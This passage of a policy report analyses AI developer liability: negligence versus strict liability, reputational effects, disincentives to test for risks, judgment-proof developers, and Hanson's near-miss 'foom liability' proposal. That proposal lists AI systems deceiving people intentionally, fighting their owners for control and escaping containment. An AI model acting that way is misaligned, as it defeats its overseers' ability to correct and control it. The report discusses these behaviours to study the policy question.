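Weil's general subsidies do not resolve this objection. He could still reply that a developer can charge for some of the extra value and can often reduce misuse without refusing everyone, for example by checking who its users are. Neither of them has measured how large the remaining loss would be.

The objection is convincing for everyday help with code or medicine, where the benefits are widespread and each accident is fairly small. It is much weaker for a model that can design a new pathogen, because few people would benefit from unrestricted public access to that ability. Hacking skills fall in between. Ramakrishnan notes that publishing a model with strong hacking abilities could help defenders more than attackers once such models are common, but he treats this as an open question.

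Several scholars therefore want different rules for different uses. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some AI harms and product liability, strict liability or new legislation to others. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a federal scheme for some uses, modelled on workers' compensation, to replace state tort claims for the harms it covered. He would leave financial and legal advice under existing principles, including a heightened duty of care. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's psychotic delusions. He thinks this would suppress few benefits, since such behaviour usually suggests negligence anyway. But product liability would not cover harm from internal use, and he worries that its focus on finished products and consumers could distort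 how courts and juries reason about a developer's conduct. He also thinks negligence may give a developer more reason to take care when it could not pay for all the harm, though he accepts that the advantages of strict liability in other cases might outweigh this.

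## How lawsuits affect reputation and the willingness to test for risks

Damages and lost business affect each other, although we have so far added them together as separate sums. A lawsuit can reveal things about a developer that customers would never have found out otherwise, and some economists think courts should award less when customers have already punished the defendant. The prospect of both losses can also discourage a developer from looking for dangers in its own models.

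Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability depends on how much safety it adds beyond what customer pressure already achieves. That comparison holds only if customers would exert the same pressure without liability. In *Law and Reputation*, Shapira objects that the strength of market forces depends partly on the legal system, so removing liability would change market discipline too.

### What customers learn from a lawsuit

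Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, list four conditions for misconduct to cost a company business: someone has to reveal it, the news has to spread, people have to believe the source, and they have to attribute the harm to a lasting fault in the company instead of bad luck. Litigation helps with all four. Internal emails come out in discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Witnesses testify under oath, so readers tend to trust what they say. Journalists who report accurately from court records face little risk of libel suits. A judge's opinion can also turn a mass of documents into a clear account of who knew what.

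A lawsuit can damage a company's reputation without reaching a verdict. The *Chicago Tribune* won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008 for an investigation of dangerous cribs and car seats, which drew on depositions and other documents from parents' lawsuits. The manufacturers had settled those cases, but the damaging documents already existed by then.

Jacob and Shapira argue that fault-based rules reveal more about defendants than strict liability does. In a negligence case, the two sides argue about what the defendant knew, what it could have done and how its conduct compares with its competitors', all of which future customers also want to know. Under strict liability, they argue mainly about whether the defendant caused the harm and how large it was. This may explain why some doctors' organisations lobbied in the 1990s to replace negligence with strict liability for malpractice, even though the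 change would have made it easier for victims to win. Insurance usually covers the damages a doctor owes, but not the harm to her reputation when a court finds her careless.

An invented example shows how much customers might learn from a verdict. Half of all developers are careless and run a 2% risk of catastrophe, while the other half are careful and run a 1% risk, the lowest they can achieve. One developer then causes a catastrophe. Customers who know nothing else should think there is a 67% chance that it was careless, because careless developers cause twice as many catastrophes. A strict liability finding that the developer caused the harm would not change this figure, but a negligence verdict would, by an amount that depends on how often courts judge conduct correctly.

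| How often courts judge conduct correctly | Chance that a developer found negligent was careless | Chance that a developer cleared of negligence was careless |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 18% |
| 60% | 75% | 57% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% |

If courts were right only half the time, their verdicts would give customers no information about whether a developer had been careless. *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes* (Fluet and Mungan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Fault-based rules inform outsiders better only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is informative enough, and otherwise that evidence can add noise. This is a concern for AI because experts disagree widely about how risky a given model is. The advantage of negligence also shrinks when careful developers are very safe. If careful developers had only a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe, customers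 could be 95% sure, even before a trial, that a developer that caused one had been careless.

Victims sometimes look for evidence of fault under strict liability too, because they need it to win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan relies on this to defend his proposal that a model's plain malfunction should count as evidence of carelessness. Victims who could win that way might investigate less, so the public would learn less. But he thinks it is arguably wrong to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. He also expects victims to keep investigating, since juries tend to award more against defendants who behaved badly.

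The lawsuit Adam Raine's family brought against OpenAI in August 2025 fits this expectation. According to Ramakrishnan's account of the complaint, the family alleges that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o and that its chief executive personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI denies carelessness and points to its published safety scorecard. The family made these allegations before discovery, so they did not come from documents that OpenAI had to hand over in the case. Discovery could confirm or undermine them, and customers would learn something either way.

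Adam Raine used the chatbot himself, so other users have a reason to care how OpenAI tested it. A trial about the worm would tell customers less about their own safety. Jacob and Shapira accept that markets react only mildly when a company harms third parties, and better information may not make customers care more about strangers. A trial could still matter to customers if it showed that a developer had hidden test results, because they might wonder what else it had hidden. Regulators and potential employees can also use court records.

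Much of this information never becomes public because most lawsuits settle, usually confidentially, and defendants will pay more for secrecy. Jacob and Shapira suggest that courts could release basic details of earlier cases once, for example, a fifth family sues the same manufacturer over the same defect. This could help with harmful chatbot conversations, which may lead to many similar lawsuits. But a catastrophe may be the first event of its kind, in which case there would be no earlier cases to disclose.

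Government investigators can also provide the information, sometimes faster than a court. In May 2016, a driver died when his Tesla hit a tractor-trailer while on Autopilot. Early press reports blamed the car's cameras, and Tesla's shares fell by 3%. Seven months later, federal investigators found no defect, and the shares rose. Some commentators thought the investigators had been too lenient because former officials had gone to work for Tesla. Jacob and Shapira therefore think lawsuits can add information even where a regulator investigates, although they expect them to add little about plane crashes, which the government already examines in detail.

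### Whether courts should subtract lost business from damages

A developer that loses customers and then pays full damages may lose more than the accident cost society. Cooter and Porat (2001) consider this problem in *Should Courts Deduct Nonlegal Sanctions from Damages?* for a legal system that aims to minimize total social costs. They start by observing that a nonlegal sanction, such as customers leaving, usually benefits someone else while it hurts the wrongdoer.

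Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. The developer loses $3 billion of profit when customers leave, and its rivals gain $2 billion by serving them. The accident costs society $11 billion, which is the $10 billion of harm plus the developer's $3 billion loss minus the rivals' $2 billion gain. If the developer pays full damages, it loses $13 billion, which is $2 billion more than society loses, so it has a reason to spend too much on avoiding the accident.

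| What the court subtracts | Damages | Developer's total loss | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $13 billion | $11 billion |
| The rivals' gain | $8 billion | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| The developer's lost business | $7 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion |

Cooter and Porat recommend, in principle, subtracting the benefit to other people from damages, which makes the developer's loss equal to society's. In practice, they would have courts subtract the burden on the wrongdoer, which a court could presumably measure more easily. In this example, that makes damages slightly too low. The two methods give the same result when rivals gain everything the developer loses. Cooter and Porat expect their proposal to reduce damages significantly.

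For harm to strangers, the same reasoning supports almost full damages. If customers hardly reacted and the developer lost only $0.3 billion of business, the court would subtract that amount from $10 billion in damages and award $9.7 billion. The proposal also makes no practical difference in a very large disaster, because a developer worth $5 billion could pay neither $200 billion nor the reduced $197 billion.

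Jacob and Shapira doubt that courts should adjust damages for reputational loss, since they think courts can hardly ever predict that loss accurately. Share prices would not solve the problem, because the fall in a company's shares after a disaster includes the damages that investors expect. A court would therefore need to know its own award before it could calculate the deduction. Some customers may also leave because of the verdict itself. The deduction would also give victims less money because other people had stopped buying from the defendant, which is hard to justify if damages are meant to compensate victims.

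### When the two penalties replace or reinforce each other

When customers carry out the threat to abandon a developer, it loses profit and they lose a useful product. They may also be punishing a careful company that was merely unlucky. Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2016), in *Product Liability versus Reputation*, base their model on these losses and conclude that liability law reduces them.

For example, a firm might save $20 once by being careless and earn $5 a year from customers who trust it. If its carelessness is always discovered and the interest rate is 10%, customers must stay away for six years before the firm loses more than it saved. If the firm must also pay $10 in damages, three years are enough. The damages partly replace the boycott, but they also make reputation work better, because customers can keep the firm careful while giving up fewer useful purchases.

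Ganuza and colleagues find that any rule making firms pay after harm occurs improves on reputation alone. They also find that negligence lowers the cost of reputational penalties more than strict liability does, and that court errors interfere with this effect.

Baker and Choi (2018), in *Reputation and Litigation*, identify another advantage of damages. In their model, a firm sells to one consumer after another, and nobody can observe how much effort it puts into quality. Raising damages leads some extra people to sue, which adds legal costs, but it also increases what the firm pays in lawsuits that people would have brought anyway. If 60 injured customers would sue for $10,000 each, and raising the award to $12,000 brings in five more, the firm pays $780,000 instead of $600,000. Of the extra $180,000, $120,000 goes to the original 60 customers and doesn't necessarily involve any more litigation.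 A heavier reputational penalty lacks this advantage, because customers have to give up more purchases to impose it.

Legal penalties may also change what people infer from the same misconduct. *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* argues that observers tend to think worse of someone who does wrong despite facing a heavy penalty. Customers might similarly judge a developer more harshly for skipping a test if it had risked having to pay ruinous damages. But heavy penalties also deter some people who are otherwise quite prone to wrongdoing, which complicates the effect.

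Adding legal liability to market discipline does not always improve safety. Manna, De Chiara and colleagues model an online marketplace that polices its sellers and whose consumers react when products cause losses. In their model, making the marketplace legally liable as well can either increase or reduce investment in safety.

These models mostly assume that buyers suffer the harm and that the firm will have future buyers to please. In Baker and Choi's model, the firm can offer to pay damages as a warranty that attracts customers. But a developer has no commercial reason to offer a warranty to a hospital that buys nothing from it. The models are therefore informative about faulty products, but they give only weak evidence that lawsuits would strengthen market discipline after a catastrophe that harms people who aren't customers. If customers would not react to such harm at all, deterrence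 would have to come entirely from damages.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Tort law can also discourage developers from studying the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious fault of liability, including the negligence rule he defends. Market pressure already discourages testing somewhat, because news of a dangerous result can damage a company's reputation, and lawsuits discourage it further. If a developer reports that its model can help people write computer worms, victims can use the report to argue that the model caused their losses. The report also proves that the developer knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. But the developer can also use the report as evidence that it took reasonable care.

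Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), which Ramakrishnan cites, examines how requiring victims to prove causation discourages companies from testing their products for harm. If nobody has studied whether a chemical causes cancer, people who fall ill will struggle to prove that it did. The lack of usage logs for a model with published weights can protect its developer in the same way.

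Consider a developer that faces a 2% risk of a catastrophe for which it would owe $2 billion. If it does no testing, victims have only a 30% chance of winning in court. Testing would let the developer reduce the risk to 1%, but if the catastrophe happened anyway, the test report would raise the victims' chance of winning to 70%. Expected damages are then:

- without testing, 2% × 30% × $2 billion = $12 million
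- with testing, 1% × 70% × $2 billion = $14 million

In this example, testing halves the chance of catastrophe but raises the damages the developer expects to pay, even before counting the cost of the tests. This happens only if the report more than doubles the victims' chance of winning, so with some other figures testing would be worthwhile. A test that let the developer remove nearly all the danger would almost always reduce its expected damages. The incentive to test is weakest for dangers that a developer can discover but do little about, and these may be the ones outsiders most need to know about.

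Ramakrishnan gives two reasons why this matters more for AI than for most products. First, the law in other industries often requires companies to gather the evidence anyway. American agencies can order tests or reports on toxic chemicals, for example, and investigate the safety of cars, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. Second, society depends heavily on AI developers to find the risks, because they have so much of the expertise and the latest information. He thinks learning more about those risks is plausibly the most urgent task in governing advanced AI.

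Strict liability would not remove developers' incentive to avoid testing for risks. Victims would have less need to prove what the developer knew, but such proof could still increase the award. Evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more damaging, because the developer could no longer avoid liability by showing that it had been careful.

*Catastrophic Liability* is more optimistic, arguing that good safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. It cites research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers. They concluded that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. This does not fully answer Ramakrishnan, because a nuclear operator has to keep many records and chooses only how good they are, while an AI developer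 may be able to avoid running a test at all.

### Penalties for ignorance and protection for testing

Ramakrishnan describes several laws that could make ignorance more expensive. They would apply once victims had won a lawsuit:

- A developer would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not employed competent and credibly independent outsiders to look regularly for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for this failure.
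- After a catastrophe, the company and its leaders could face further penalties for not using a specific precaution that a comparable developer had used, if the omission plausibly caused the disaster.

Evaluators' independence could be difficult to establish. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test models, and he supposes that many of these founders still own shares or options in their old employers. The organisations also need the companies' permission to study the models, so an evaluator may fear losing access if it reports too many problems.

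A law could instead protect developers that look for danger and document what they find. Ramakrishnan's list does not include this, but *Product liability should reward firm transparency* (Artigot, Ganuza and colleagues, 2016) offers an argument for it. The paper concludes that the liability standard should depend on how open a firm is about quality and safety, even when that openness does not help the court decide whether the product was defective.

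The table applies both approaches to the developer in the testing example, assuming the developer is worth $5 billion. The penalty doubles the damages if the developer has not tested its model. The protection lowers the victims' chance of winning to 20% if the developer has tested properly and kept records. All amounts are expected damages in millions of dollars.

| Rule | $2 billion harm, no testing | $2 billion harm, testing | $200 billion harm, no testing | $200 billion harm, testing |
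|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | 12 | 14 | 30 | 35 |
| Double damages for not testing | 24 | 14 | 30 | 35 |
| Protection for documented testing | 12 | 4 | 30 | 10 |

Double damages make testing worthwhile when the harm is $2 billion but make no difference when it is $200 billion, because ordinary damages already take everything the developer has. Protection encourages testing in both cases, but most victims would go uncompensated whenever the developer had tested. Personal liability could still frighten directors whose company was bankrupt, although their wealth would cover very little of the harm.

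Protection could also reward paperwork instead of real investigation. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which formal compliance procedures allowed people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge about safety. An AI developer could do the same by choosing tests it expected its model to pass. A court would then have to decide whether the testing had been good enough, with the usual difficulties of proving negligence.

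The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025, would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a provider refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless it proved otherwise. Such a rule makes test reports harder to hide, but it gives companies no reason to commission tests that the law does not already require.

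Ramakrishnan thinks his proposals deserve consideration but doubts that they could do enough, because liability inherently creates the incentive to avoid evidence. The penalties he proposes also depend on a successful lawsuit, so a developer would escape them if it left too little evidence for victims to win. He especially doubts that his proposals would work for harms large enough to bankrupt a developer. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate their models and to let independent experts or officials check that they do so before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed safety regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but two years later he wrote that they were emerging.

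## When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

Ramakrishnan's doubt about penalties for a developer that a disaster would bankrupt also applies to ordinary damages, because victims cannot collect more than the company has. Liability therefore deters a firm less when the firm could not pay the full damages it would owe, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

### Acting as if the harm were smaller

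Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the standard model. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes a loss of L. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L.

Suppose the firm has assets of y, which are less than L. Under strict liability it can lose only y, so if it is neutral towards risk it minimises

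x + p(x) × y.

The firm does not count harm above y, the most it can pay. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000.

The firm stops spending on safety when another dollar would save it less than a dollar. At that point, another dollar would still prevent L/y dollars of harm overall. For a developer with $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of harm, that is $40. If the developer can choose only among the three programmes in the earlier example, it buys the basic one.

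Precautions that make a disaster smaller are worth even less to the developer. Suppose it could build a way to stop the worm halfway, limiting the damage to $100 billion. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, this would save the public $1 billion of expected harm. The developer would gain nothing, because a $100 billion disaster would still bankrupt it.

Limited assets also encourage too much activity. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. For the $5 billion developer, a release with the basic programme has an expected cost of $60 million, which combines $10 million for the programme with a 1% chance of losing $5 billion. It will release the model if it expects to earn more than that, even though the expected cost to society is $2.01 billion.

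Such a firm has little reason to insure itself voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims, and for the developer the share would be 97.5%. At a 1% risk, a fair premium for $200 billion of cover would be $2 billion, while the developer's expected loss without insurance would be $50 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers requiring firms to insure or hold enough assets, and warns that either rule may shut out firms whose activities are worthwhile.

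### Whether negligence works better near bankruptcy

A firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability, care only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay. Shavell shows that a firm with very few assets will ignore the negligence standard and take only as much care as it would under strict liability. But a somewhat richer firm will meet the standard even if its assets are less than the possible harm, and will take more care than it would under strict liability.

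Ramakrishnan uses this result to defend a negligence standard for AI. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage with the safer release and $5 trillion with the other, which is considerably more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, since it has a 1% chance of losing everything either way. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury to clear the developer.

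Suppose the developer has $500 billion, and choosing the safer release would raise its chance of winning in court by 20 percentage points. That would be worth 1% × 20% × $500 billion, or $1 billion, to the developer, while reducing the expected harm to the public by $40 billion. The developer might still choose the more dangerous release if it earned over $1 billion more, but strict liability would give it no reason to choose the safer one.

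The next table compares the two rules for the developer with three safety programmes. It assumes that victims always win under strict liability but win under negligence only if the developer has done less than the court requires.

| Amount at stake | Strict liability | Negligence, advanced programme required | Negligence, comprehensive programme required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Basic | Basic | Basic |
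| $5 billion | Basic | Advanced | Basic |
| $20 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| $35 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive |
| $50 billion | Comprehensive | Advanced | Comprehensive |

If the court requires the advanced programme, the developer complies once $4 billion is at stake, compared with $8 billion under strict liability. For the comprehensive programme, the threshold is $30 billion instead of $37.5 billion. These figures and the variations below are this report's own calculations.

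Negligence therefore helps but does not fully solve the problem. Ramakrishnan writes that it would give his $5 billion developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive programme, depending on how closely courts tie reasonable care to the reduction in risk. This holds only for the advanced programme, because the comprehensive one costs $190 million more than the basic one and would save the developer only $50 million in expected damages. If a court followed Hand's formula and required the comprehensive programme, the developer would adopt only the basic one. A lower standard that required only the advanced programme would lead it to adopt that programme instead. For a developer with $50 billion at stake, however, the lower standard would mean less safety than strict liability.

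The advantage of negligence also depends on what courts and customers do after a disaster:

- Courts have to judge conduct fairly accurately. If they require the advanced programme, they have to judge correctly about 87% of the time before the $5 billion developer will comply.
- A careless developer has to pay even when care might have made no difference. Half of the catastrophes that happen with the basic programme would also have happened with the advanced one. If courts could identify those cases and awarded nothing in them, the thresholds would return to $8 billion and $37.5 billion, the same as under strict liability. Merely reducing the damages in proportion would leave the thresholds at $4 billion and $30 billion, because half of $200 billion would still bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan's examples of judges who relaxed the proof of causation therefore matter here too.
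- A verdict in the developer's favour has to save most of its value. If customers and investors would take more than $2 billion of its $5 billion after a catastrophe whatever the court decided, the developer would go back to the basic programme. In this narrow case, a stronger reaction from customers makes the developer less safe.

Another objection is that Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't use up money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. Victims can't collect money that the firm has already spent on safety, so a firm that may go bankrupt pays for safety partly at their expense. Trout notes that this matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the example, the amount needed for the advanced programme falls only from $8 billion to $7.97 billion under strict liability, and rises only from $4 billion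 to $4.01 billion under negligence.

Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best testing practices will give them some protection from bankruptcy. He thinks the lawyer has no such argument under strict liability, so businesspeople and programmers would make more of the decisions. But the lawyer would still have an argument, because a test that makes a disaster less likely also makes bankruptcy less likely. It may just be a weaker one, since "we will probably win in court" may well persuade a board more easily than "we have reduced a 1% risk to 0.5%".

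### Companies that keep their wealth out of reach

A firm can also become judgment-proof on purpose. Under the usual rule of limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. The same rule generally protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. A rich company can therefore put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets, or pay a small independent firm to do it.

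Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied how companies avoid liability for workplace hazards that cause disease many years later. Damages could be very large by the time workers fell ill, and the delay gave companies plenty of time to limit what they would owe, for example by handing the dangerous parts of production to other firms. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s strengthened the incentive to do this. Ringleb and Wiggins found that the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors then changed substantially, and concluded that such divestment might be a significant problem. Small firms can enter an industry for many other reasons, though, so the pattern does not show that most of them entered to avoid liability.

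Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, ran a cleaner test. American courts had disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court settled the matter in a way that gave parents in some parts of the country more protection, while parents elsewhere already had similar protection. Akey and Appel compared how pollution changed in the two groups, which removes the effect of changes common to both.

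Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from liability increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% without producing more. Akey and Appel attribute the rise to lower investment in equipment that reduces pollution. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides about the study, reports that production-related pollution abatement fell by 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel also report that the increase in emissions came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries. The judgment-proof model predicts this pattern, because a parent gains most from protection when its subsidiary could not pay by itself.

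This is good evidence that the amount a company can lose affects what it spends on safety. But it concerns routine emissions, so the 5% to 9% figure cannot be used to estimate how much limited liability would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe.

A large technology company could train its riskiest models in a subsidiary, or invest in a start-up that trains them. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, for example. If a catastrophe bankrupted OpenAI, Microsoft could lose its investment, but victims could not normally claim its other assets merely because it owned shares. They would need to show that Microsoft itself had done something wrong, such as knowingly approving a rushed release, as one complaint about GPT-4o alleges.

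### A gamble after the first disaster

A developer may be more dangerous after causing a disaster than before. Suppose it has $5 billion left and owes $6 billion to its first victims. If it closes now, the victims get all $5 billion and the shareholders get nothing. Its managers could instead rush out a new model that has a 20% chance of earning $10 billion and an 80% chance of losing $3 billion. The table shows what each group would get, in billions of dollars.

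| | Close now | New model succeeds | New model fails | Average if it releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First victims | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Shareholders | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |

The release loses $0.4 billion on average, but the shareholders gain $1.8 billion from it because the first victims bear the losses. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. If the rushed model also carried a 2% risk of a $200 billion catastrophe, the expected harm to a new group of strangers would be $4 billion. That risk would cost the shareholders about $36 million on average, or 2% of the $1.8 billion they hope to gain.

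Creditors or a bankruptcy court might take control before the managers could take this gamble. But lawsuits over a complicated disaster can last for years, and the managers may stay in charge during that time. Even then, they may prefer caution if they want to keep their jobs. Gormley and Matsa (2010) examined how companies respond to the risk of large liabilities in *Growing Out of Trouble?* and concluded that corporate governance is particularly important in such companies. A manager who owns many shares may see the gamble very differently from one on a salary.

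A start-up can face a similar temptation without having caused any disaster. Trout describes how leading firms in a struggling industry might stake everything on a risky new product to drive out their competitors. He also notes that in Evans and Gilpatric's model of owners who fear losing their firm, a firm with somewhat more money does not always take more care when a major product launch will lead either to great success or to failure. There is little direct evidence on how AI developers would behave. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach do not test the theory, because the company was nowhere near insolvency.

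### Expecting the government to help

A developer may also expect the government to bear some of the cost. Trout points out that governments cannot convincingly promise to abandon a critical industry or the victims of a major disaster. He calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard." For it to arise with AI, a catastrophe would have to be large enough to force an emergency response, and politicians would have to consider the industry too important to lose. He thinks the first condition holds until experts can rule out more of the catastrophic risks. He thinks the second is becoming more likely because recent American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as vital to national security and the economy.

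The effect on safety depends on whom the government rescues. The developer has as much to lose as before if the government helps the victims only after letting the shareholders lose everything, but less if it saves the shareholders. A developer with $50 billion at stake buys the comprehensive programme if it is sure that a catastrophe would cost it everything, but buys the advanced one if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the government would save its shareholders in full.

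Help can also take less obvious forms, such as emergency services, cheap loans or generous government contracts. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP relied on the government's emergency response and funds, although Trout's brief look at the case suggests that little of this help was ultimately free. He also cites the American terrorism insurance programme, in which the government backs private insurers and charges nearly flat rates. It seems to have made insurers less careful than comparable programmes in other developed countries did.

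An AI disaster might instead turn politicians against the industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power. A developer that expects this has more to lose from a disaster. Trout observes that a backlash and a bailout partly exclude each other, so someone who predicts a severe backlash should worry less about bailouts.

### What today's developers could pay

The example of a $5 billion developer overstates the problem for the largest AI companies. Trout asked in 2025 which developers a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so he thought it extremely unlikely that any of them would be unable to pay. He was less sure about start-ups, whose main assets were software, brands and skilled staff who could leave. OpenAI probably did not have $20 billion in cash, but it might have raised the money from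 investors if the disaster had not frightened them away. xAI had valuable computers and the support of Elon Musk.

Trout concluded that being unable to pay was not the main reason for major developers to neglect safety, and that competition and other pressures mattered at least as much. This surprised him, because he and Weil had each argued the opposite in earlier work.

His figures are already out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in August 2026 that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion a year later. This growth strengthens his conclusion about a $20 billion liability.

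However, Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not as an estimate of how much damage AI could do. BP's bill for a single oil spill was about $65 billion, more than three times as much. The table shows what share of three possible harms a company could pay if victims could somehow collect its entire market value.

| Company and value | $20 billion harm | $200 billion harm | $5 trillion harm |
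|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, about $6 billion in 2025 | 30% | 3% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, $300 billion in March 2025 | All | All | 6% |
| OpenAI, $852 billion in March 2026 | All | All | 17% |
| A company worth $2 trillion | All | All | 40% |

The last column also applies to harms other than computer worms. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, damages would total $200 billion for 40,000 deaths and $5 trillion for a million. The $5 trillion is more than four times the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at roughly $1.1 trillion.

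The table overstates what victims would receive. A start-up's market value depends mostly on what investors expect it to earn later, and a disaster could destroy those expectations within days. Staff might leave, and there might be no buyers for the model that caused the harm. This loss of value reduces compensation more than deterrence, because owners still lose the value that victims cannot collect. A start-up worth $50 billion with only $5 billion of saleable assets may therefore have a strong reason to avoid bankruptcy, even though it could compensate few victims.

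For the largest companies, such as OpenAI, proof, causation and the limit on claims for pure economic loss are probably bigger obstacles than ability to pay, at least for harms up to a few hundred billion dollars. A $200 billion judgment would not exceed OpenAI's value, so a 19% chance of losing in court would create an expected loss of about $38 billion, enough to make the comprehensive programme worthwhile. A developer worth $50 billion could lose only that much, so it would need to face about a 75% chance of losing to have the same incentive.

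Smaller developers remain a concern because several might one day be able to release a model as dangerous as today's most advanced ones, and their finances are hard to predict. Trout expects start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) or not judgment-proof at all. A crash in AI investment could quickly move some from the second group to the first.

### Harms that no court could judge

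No company, however rich, could pay for a disaster that destroyed a large part of the world economy, and after a severe enough one there might be no working court to hear the case. A developer's leaders have a serious motive for caution because they could lose their own lives and families in such a disaster, but liability adds nothing to that motive.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion accident and a 0.01% chance of killing everyone. Under strict liability, a rich developer would expect to pay $200 million in damages for the first risk and nothing for the second. If a $50 million precaution would remove only the second risk, liability would give the developer no reason to pay for it.

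Trout calls such risks obviously uninsurable, at least commercially, but expects efforts to prevent lesser catastrophes to reduce them to the extent that the risks are correlated. A developer that learned to keep its agents inside a test environment, to avoid another breach like the one at Hugging Face, might also become better at containing a far more dangerous model. But checking customers' identities could stop many criminals from writing worms without making it any harder for a model to escape its developer's control. Damages can influence the risk of escape only if smaller accidents come first and courts award extra damages for the greater danger those accidents reveal, as Weil proposes for near misses.

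## Extra damages after near misses

A developer worth $5 billion can't pay for a $200 billion catastrophe, but it may first cause smaller accidents that it can pay for. Suppose the criminal's first version of the worm has a flaw that stops it after a few hundred offices, causing $10 million of damage. This is a near miss, meaning a small, compensable incident that shows a risk of a far larger one. Some scholars would make the developer pay far more than $10 million for this incident, so that it also pays for having risked the catastrophe. The developer would then owe the money while it could still pay and courts could still collect.

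### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson suggested extra damages after near misses in a blog post, *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson was less worried about this than some people are, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and impose little burden if it was low.

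He pointed out that the disaster requires many things to go wrong in the same system. The system has to find an unusually large improvement to itself, keep growing, change its values, and then hide its plans or fight off its owners. Events in which only some of these things happen should be much more common. If owners had to pay heavy damages for those events, with higher damages for events closer to disaster, they would also work to avoid the disaster itself.

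Hanson proposed strict liability for certain harms involving AI, with damages of

D = (M + H) × Fᵏ.

H is the harm the victims suffered. Lawmakers would choose M, an amount above zero, and F, a number above one. The exponent k counts how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm. Seven concern the system: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owner monitored it negligently. If M and H are both $10 million and F is 2, the developer owes $20 million when none of the conditions applies, $160 million when three do, and $5.12 billion when all eight do.

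Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of such a disaster, said he could see the scheme helping if it applied worldwide. Weil (2024) explains in *The limits of liability* that this condition matters because AI development may move away from a country that imposes strong liability, and victims may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with few assets where they live. A blogger who replied in a post also called *foom liability* at first read Hanson's plan as a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to a pause.

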